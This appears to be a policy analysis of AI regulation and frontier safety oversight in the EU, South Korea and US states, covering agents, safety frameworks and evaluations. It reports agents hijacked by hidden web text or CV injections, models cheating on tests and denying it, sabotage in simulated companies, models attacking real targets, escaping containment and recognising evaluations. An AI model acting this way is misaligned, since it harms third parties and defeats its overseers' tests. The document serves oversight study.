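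Gardhouse and colleagues find that Article 15 sets the wrong performance measures for agents. Accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and many of an agent's tasks have none. An agent allocating limited housing assistance, for instance, has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities. Robustness fits better, but the Act mostly treats it as resistance to technical faults, achieved through backups and fail-safes. These don't help when an agent works perfectly but pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. Article 9 is more promising because it requires risk management throughout the system's life. However, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying information, and much of an agent's behaviour depends on choices made by the provider's customer.

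People can misuse AI agents by using them to commit crimes or by hijacking someone else's. Gardhouse and colleagues give an example of each. A group, probably backed by the Chinese state, used Claude-based agents for espionage, and hidden text on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal passwords and code. They conclude that the Act places its most specific duties against misuse on the developers of systemic-risk models. Most safeguards work best against a single harmful request and are much weaker when an agent does damage through a long series of innocent-looking steps.

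The criticism of Article 15 is less convincing for simple hijacking. For example, an applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the agent to rank that CV first. The Article requires protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to describe this trick well. But the protection is mandatory only if the agent is classed as high-risk.

Their findings on oversight are the most serious for the hiring example. Article 14 requires a system that people can understand, override and halt in a safe state. A stop button only helps if someone notices the problem in time, and some actions, such as sending a rejection email, cannot be undone. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each application, checking all 200 would take nearly 17 hours, and the employer would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. A busy recruiter is more likely to check only the top ten.

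Gardhouse and colleagues add that providers must design for oversight, while deployers have no clear duty to put those measures into practice. That may overstate the gap, since deployers must follow the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to describe the oversight measures. Their point about the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is better supported. In this assessment, a deployer sets out who a system could harm and how it will address that harm. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit or insurance assessments, so most private employers don't have to do one.

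Companies struggle to classify AI systems by risk even when no agents are involved. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the German appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before legislators agreed on the final text, so the figure may be lower now.

### Turning vague duties into tests

The problem extends beyond agents. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) argues that legislators wrote Articles 8 to 15 with predictive AI in mind, such as a program that scores loan applicants. That kind of program has a limited range of outputs and normally gives the same answer to the same question, whereas a language model produces open-ended text and often answers the same question differently. The paper identifies seven gaps, including how to check open-ended text for bias and how to supervise a system that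 retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds.

They describe a high-risk chatbot that gives credit advice by looking up information in a collection of documents. The company assesses the chatbot when it launches. Three weeks later it updates the documents, and the share of answers containing invented information rises from 4% to 9%. They read the Act as requiring no new assessment, because the model itself hasn't changed and so the system has not undergone a "substantial modification". That reading is probably too narrow. The Act's definition depends on whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and more than doubling the error rate might well do so, though the company would have to notice the increase first.

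Paul and Nandy propose 43 automatic checks that run before and after each release. One requires a new assessment whenever the documents change. Another tests for bias by changing only one detail in a request, such as the person's gender, and comparing the answers. The bias test is a useful response to the argument that agents' tasks have no correct answers. An employer can check whether a CV falls down the ranking when the name at the top changes from Thomas to Fatima, even if nobody can say for certain which of 200 applicants is best.

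For oversight, they sort actions by potential damage. The system waits for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible, and people review a sample of its routine work. In the hiring example, a random sample would include some of the 190 applicants the recruiter never looked at.

In two company deployments, the checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, including three violations serious enough to bring penalties, with about 75% less labour. Two deployments is a small sample, and neither was the kind of agent that worries Gardhouse and colleagues. The method also relies on the provider to declare and justify its own threshold for "appropriate" robustness. A declared number is easier to challenge than a vague promise, but it can still be too low. Paul and Nandy wrote for a deadline of 2 August 2026, which the Digital Omnibus has since moved to December 2027 for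 uses such as credit scoring. Companies in those areas have sixteen more months to build such checks and are not legally required to finish sooner.

### Does the Act already cover agents?

The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are subject to the rules for both AI systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Staes-Polet argues the same in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, written for The Future Society, a non-profit. The Commission adds that developers of systemic-risk models must consider how agents will use them, but it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". According to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, those views left some doubt about whether every agent qualifies as an AI system.

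The reply is strong where a duty doesn't depend on the agent's intended purpose. The ban on manipulating vulnerable people into serious harm covers agents just as it covers any other system. The duties on the largest developers apply before anyone has decided how to use the model, and they suit dangers that start with the model's own abilities, such as cyberattacks.

A wide range of ordinary damage falls between those bans and the duties on the largest models. In 2025 a start-up's agent revealed confidential information about a planned acquisition to an outsider, then sent an unprompted apology. The Act covers such an agent as an AI system, but sharing business secrets is not an Annex III use, so the provider would owe none of the high-risk duties. Other law may help the injured company afterwards, but the Act would have required little to prevent the leak. The Commission is right that the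 Act covers agents, but that is little evidence that its duties reduce the risk.

The draft guidelines go further than the Commission's reply because they would make many general-purpose agents high-risk by default. They also give companies a strong incentive to rule out high-risk uses in everything they publish. If most companies do, responsibility will fall on employers and other customers, who have the least technical knowledge.

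The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) takes a better approach in its new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. The ban covers even a provider that never intended such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate, and a disclaimer is not a defence. Legislators could apply the same test to agents and hiring. But almost every use is foreseeable for a product that can do almost anything, so they would have to limit the provider's duties to safeguards it can realistically build.

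Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want regulators to concentrate on the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and connects them to other systems. Regulators would then focus on the tools and permissions that determine what an agent can do. The Omnibus has also improved supervision in one way. When companies in the same group make both the model and the agent, the AI Office generally supervises both and can trace a failure from one to the other. An employer outside the group that uses the agent still answers to a national authority.

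### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also regulates AI by use, through a category called high-impact AI. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) gives healthcare and nuclear safety as examples and reports that such systems need human oversight. The Act has a separate category, high-performance AI, for models above its compute threshold. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that a system in both categories has to meet both sets of requirements.

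A Korean company can decide for itself whether its AI is high-impact or ask a government agency to decide, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The second option would help the agent company in the hiring example, which in the EU has to classify its own product without knowing whether the authorities will agree. But an official can assess only the uses a company describes, so the procedure does not solve the problem of users who keep finding new uses for a product.

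South Korea's rules have not been tested much. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the government promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. The fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the responsible ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

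Colorado came closer than any other US state to copying the EU's high-risk class, but it repealed and replaced its law before the law took effect. The Colorado AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026. Industry criticism and a federal lawsuit followed, and according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The original law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive".

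The new law, SB 26-189, drops the high-risk class. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law removes the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

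This test seems to suit general-purpose agents better than the EU's, because it depends on what part a tool played in a decision. An employer that relied on an agent's ranking of 200 applicants could hardly argue that the law didn't apply because the agent's maker had intended it for something else. But the employer would owe the applicants mainly notice, records and human review, which is much less than the EU's high-risk rules require.

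## What the laws require of the largest developers

The company that trained a model has legal duties regardless of what its customers do with it. For the most capable models, these duties are the main legal protection against large-scale harm. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to write down how they will control severe risks, but none sets a numerical limit on how much risk is acceptable.

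### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every GPAI provider to summarise its training data and inform companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers must also draw up technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that they must give the AI Office information about the model on request. A provider could meet all of these requirements without testing the model for safety.

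For systemic-risk models, *Article 55* adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and tampering.

The second duty is the broadest, and *Article 55* gives almost no detail on how to fulfil it. The voluntary Code of Practice does. The article also requires a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European technical standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

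At the end of July 2026, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Articles 53 and 55 still bind Meta, which has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, but following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

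### One model's path through the Code

Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues chaired the groups that wrote the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Suppose a signatory plans a model that will write software and run as an agent, and expects training to take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. Its timetable might look like this.

| Date | What the developer does |
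|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Notifies the Commission that the model will cross the threshold |
| By 29 March 2027 | Approves its safety framework, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
| March to August 2027 | Trains the model, with quick tests at points that it has chosen in advance |
| August 2027 | Completes a full risk assessment |
| 1 September 2027 | Releases the model and gives the AI Office a Model Report |
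| 1 March 2028 | Updates the report, if this is still one of its most capable models and its abilities have changed |
| By 1 September 2028 | Reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it |

The framework covers how the company tests for danger, who is responsible, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will need as its models improve. The company must also include an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

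The developer then identifies the risks, beginning with the four that the Code requires it to assess. Two of these, weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, mainly concern what the model lets other people do. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer must also consider a longer list of other risks, including major accidents, discrimination and damage to public mental health, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of those kinds.

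For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios and runs tests. Testers need at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario, and access to the tools that customers are likely to connect to the model. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or with a word such as "moderate".

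Next comes the decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The developer defines tiers of risk in terms of measurable abilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, the company in the example might choose these:

1. The model helps a beginner exploit flaws that are already public.
2. The model finds and exploits unknown flaws under an expert's guidance.
3. The model breaks into a well-defended company network without human help.

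Suppose the tests put the model in the second tier. The company's framework might allow release at this level if the company monitors use and restricts the riskiest functions to vetted customers. The company must justify that choice and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers bypass the safeguards. A competitor could decide that the same abilities need only a simple filter. Both companies would have gone through the Code's steps, though the AI Office might reject the competitor's justification.

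If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot proceed with developing, releasing or using the model under the Code of Practice until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The Code's suggested safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse some requests and opening access in stages. The company chooses which to use but must make sure they withstand deliberate attack.

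The security rules are more exact. Among other threats, the company must plan for attacks by an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also guard against insiders, a term that includes a model trying to copy itself out of the company's computers. The description of the outside group is one of the few fixed standards in the chapter, and it may soon be outdated, because attackers with capable AI agents could need fewer people and less money.

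In the Model Report, the company explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The company must update the report if a change undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include giving the model new tools or more computing power to produce answers. This requirement partly makes up for a weakness of the training compute threshold, which counts neither, but it applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class.

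### What the American states require

SB 53's main duties are in California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its cybersecurity, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

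The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion. Suppose a company's framework allowed it to release a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, as long as it monitored its users. If the company released the model and monitored its users, it would comply with its framework. California would have a case if the company failed to monitor them or misled the public about the danger.

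California's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the EU's four compulsory risks. It has no equivalent of harmful manipulation, so a campaign that used a model to deceive millions of voters would fall outside it. Its part on cyberattacks covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to plan a billion-dollar attack but approved each step itself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition too. The EU's definition of cyber risk includes making such attacks much easier for criminals. But California's definition also covers risks that arise before release, because *Labor Code section 1107*, part of SB 53's whistleblower protections, includes risks from developing and storing a model.

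New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Both laws require the largest developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The legislature wrote in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but a finding explains why lawmakers acted and does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves, but its yearly audit should make those frameworks harder for companies to ignore.

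The state laws mainly hold a company to its own promises. The EU goes further, because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risk whatever their frameworks contain. The AI Office can require a provider to add safeguards or withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This amounts to a minimum level of safety, but nobody will know how high it is until the Commission or a court applies it to a real model.

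In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter and broader bill intended to prevent catastrophic harm. A State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than that bill and "very light-touch".

### What companies have promised

These laws rely heavily on frameworks, so the quality of the frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and up to 100% for a detailed, firm commitment. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than definite promises. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed the results.

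Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Most companies could have done much better by copying their rivals, since combining the best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%.

The total scores reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Two of the gaps are more worrying than the totals. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The first gap is a serious weakness in laws that have to keep working as models change, because a new danger may not fit any category in a company's framework.

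These scores measure what developers promise, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues give an example of how little a promise may bind a developer. A draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out.

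The scores also may not apply to the documents that regulators will enforce. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but the study scored its older, more comprehensive policy. OpenAI has written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both SB 53 and the EU's rules. A company with two documents could put its most ambitious promises in the one with less legal force. SB 53's ban on misleading statements limits this tactic, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep every promise in that document.

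### Promises that change without notice

A company can also rewrite its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 updates by seven developers. For each significant change, the study examined whether readers could learn of it from the company's own account of the update.

Companies published an account of the changes with eight of the updates. They left out 30% of the 392 significant changes in those updates and described another 34% too vaguely for readers to tell what had changed or in which direction. They omitted or vaguely described 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

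Across all 12 updates, 75% of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure overstates the trend because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings were just under half of all significant changes. The exact percentages are also uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and only other AI models checked the results independently.

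Neither the EU nor California does much to stop developers from changing promises in their safety frameworks without clearly disclosing each change. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with a general explanation that doesn't mention the individual promises it changed. In Zhu's sample, readers could not properly identify 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, though eight updates are too few to judge the law's effect.

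As a remedy, Zhu proposes that companies list every significant change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would supply most of that information and take little effort to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026, which removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic explained that decision at length, but Zhu found that it did not mention 27 of the revision's 86 significant changes.

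### Did the companies lower their own bar?

Critics of the EU's approach argue that companies helped write weak rules and were then free to interpret them. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this influence and discretion together could weaken the limits on AI agents.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying. They found that US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers. About 350 organisations from civil society, universities and European business had more limited access. The Commission replied that all participants had equal opportunities to take part.

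One change to the text fits the critics' account. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which could have given outsiders a fixed way to check each commitment, and warned that the final Code would not have any either. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Lobbying may not have been the cause, because there was also a technical reason to leave the indicators out. In risk analysis, even the best features of all 12 frameworks combined scored only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

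The Code also requires more of its signatories than they had promised in their own voluntary frameworks, although lobbying may well have weakened it. CSET describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". The framework scores support this, at least on paper, because every company did badly at defining acceptable risk, and the Code now requires measurable tiers, a written justification and a safety margin.

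Defenders of flexible rules argue that fixed technical requirements would be out of date within months. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Code tries to keep pace by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming them, so signatories have to improve as testing improves, without any amendment to the text. The drawback is that the companies that do most of the research also largely determine what the state of the art is.

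### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice voluntarily paused some of its most advanced work. The first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company announced in August that it had halted some training for two weeks, and that many jobs stayed on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

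The pauses count against the strongest version of the critics' case, because OpenAI accepted a costly delay that no regulator had ordered. A company that sets its own safety standards does not always make them as weak as it can. But OpenAI also decided when it was safe to start again, and SB 53 would have required it to stop only if its own framework did.

The EU's position is less clear. OpenAI had signed the Code, which forbids signatories from continuing development while they consider the risk unacceptable. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies OpenAI's risk assessments to models the company has released and, "in some cases", to those it uses internally, so a research model still in training might not be covered.

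Defenders can point to how quickly the safeguards changed, since a law that copied the procedure OpenAI announced in August would have been out of date within three months. Under that procedure, monitoring tools were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By November, OpenAI had cut off live internet access for its frontier training and built a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

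Yet a company's freedom to update its safety rules is useful only if it does so before something goes wrong, and OpenAI's rules had not kept up either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the first pause, it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

The defenders' argument is convincing for technical details such as alert times, but much less so for the results that safeguards should achieve. A law could require developers to be able to stop any training run quickly, to keep untested models away from outside systems, and to get independent agreement before restarting after a containment failure. These duties don't depend on a particular technique and would not have gone out of date between August and November. The AI Office can already require extra safeguards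 for models on the EU market, while California would have to amend SB 53.

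## Safety tests and outside audits

A developer that has to assess severe risks needs evidence of what its model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards work. The developer usually gathers this evidence itself and has an interest in reassuring results. Outsiders can check the results if they get access. But the newest models often identify their situation as a possible test, which makes the results harder to trust no matter who runs the test.

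### Three kinds of evidence

A capability test checks whether a model can do a dangerous task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps by itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. A failure would have been weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

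Successful results can also mislead, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have a skill it lacks. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one set of cyber tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

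A behaviour test, or alignment evaluation, checks whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. UK AISI has models work as coding agents in a simulated AI company and watches for sabotage. In one round, it found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while the newer Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. AISI warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

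A safety case is a written argument that puts such evidence together and concludes that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this form. Its section on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. They include these four:

- the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities;
- severe misalignment that runs through a whole model, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely;
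- if such misalignment exists anyway, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe;
- the company has considered the right threats.

This structure lets a reader see which parts of the argument depend on others. If the behaviour tests were worthless, the second claim would lose much of its support, and Anthropic would have to rely more on the models' limited abilities and on safeguards that it rates as only somewhat likely to work. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

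### When the law requires an outsider

Current AI regulation mostly doesn't require outside audits. Developers can use their own staff for the evaluations that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires. Signatories to the Code of Practice are also expected to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. California only requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outsiders took part, so a developer could lawfully report that none did.

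Yearly audits begin in Illinois on 1 January 2028. Auditors will have little to measure a company against except its own safety framework, so the audits should be better at catching broken commitments than weak ones. If a company commits to having outside biologists test every new model, the auditor can ask to see the contracts and the results, but almost any testing will satisfy a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

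Yearly audits are also infrequent for companies that release several models a year. A developer could train a model, use it internally, release it and replace it between two audits.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest right of access. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can use this power when a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act leaves routine testing before release to the provider.

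Two new bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced them on 1 June, two months before the office gained its enforcement powers. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped chair the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. It advises on how to evaluate models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about recent losses of control over models. The Advisory Forum draws on industry, universities and civil society, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a permanent seat there. The seat gives ENISA a regular say in how the Act works, but not access to unreleased models.

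The UK has almost the opposite arrangement. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its technical staff regularly test models before release, but only with developers' consent. In an article summarised by the Future of Life Institute, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain points out that AISI published its cyber tests of Mythos Preview within six days. He recommends combining British expertise with the EU's legal powers. This seems right, because each side has what the other lacks. AISI has shown that a public body can keep up with a new model, but a developer with something to hide could refuse to take part.

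### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic's models and safety arguments several times in 2026, on terms that varied a good deal. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic did not pay METR but could review and edit the summary.

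A more important review, of Anthropic's August safety case, followed on 20 October. In the safety case, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

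That finding is much less reassuring than it first appears, because each new model weakens the part of a safety case that rests on limited ability. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them, so anyone who read only that version would have had too favourable a picture.

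The review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so METR could not check the claims against raw records. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The review assessed the risk as of July, and by the time it appeared, METR had already published its test of a newer model.

On 15 October Anthropic announced closer cooperation with the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings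 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Two METR publications from 5 November show what greater access can add. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, the level at which it thought self-improving AI might become a concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

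Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. This is much better than giving the company a veto, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

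### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of its real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, 1,000 test runs would almost certainly reveal the problem. But suppose it suspects a test in 96% of those runs and behaves perfectly in each of them. Only the other 40 runs could reveal the problem, and there is about a 67% chance (0.99^40) that the testers would see no harm in any of them and report a clean result.

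That is the worst case, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and believing it may not change what the model does. But the problem has already limited real assessments. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the evaluator Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. They recognised tests so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The post adds that Mythos sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counting such mentions can underestimate how often a model recognises tests.

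Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, as an incident at AISI showed. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access but without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

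One possible excuse is that the model thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise to test this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

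Good behaviour is much harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of tests. A regulator that received only the scores could not tell which explanation is right.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. UK AISI reported that models considered whether they were being tested much less often in its simulated company than in Petri, the open-source Anthropic testing tool on which it had built the simulation. The December figure suggests that newer models may be noticing tests despite such improvements, though the two results may not come from comparable tests. A law that named an approved test would soon have this problem, which is a reason to prefer the Code's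 looser wording.

### Rost's argument about disclosure

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well for simple systems but fails for those that can adapt to their own evaluation. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is one of the simple systems. Its developer keeps the method secret, but it is an ordinary statistical model, so any competent statistician could check it if a court forced the developer to disclose it.

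A frontier model may behave differently when it is being evaluated, so an inspector could have all of its parameters and training records and still not know how it will behave in use. Rost calls this adversarial opacity. Voluntary safety commitments have a different problem, which he calls self-referential opacity. The company writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, so publishing more information doesn't help much if nobody outside the company has the authority to act on it.

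Rost rated six forms of oversight on six criteria from political theory. These are his ratings for the three that matter most here:

| Criterion | EU AI Act | UK institute | Companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: gives reasons that people bound by it could accept | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability: someone must explain failures and face consequences | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
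| Corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop the AI | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination: affected people can contest decisions | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity: the right level of government decides | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Institutional resilience: it keeps working under stress | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The Act does better on corrigibility than the UK institute, which can't block a release, because European authorities can order a product off the market. The Act's "strained" rating for accountability reflects heavy reliance on companies' self-assessments and the slow appointment of national authorities. Only three of the 27 member states had named both required authorities by early 2025. The ratings describe the position in early 2026, before the Scientific Panel existed or the AI Office could fine developers, so some may now be a little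 too low.

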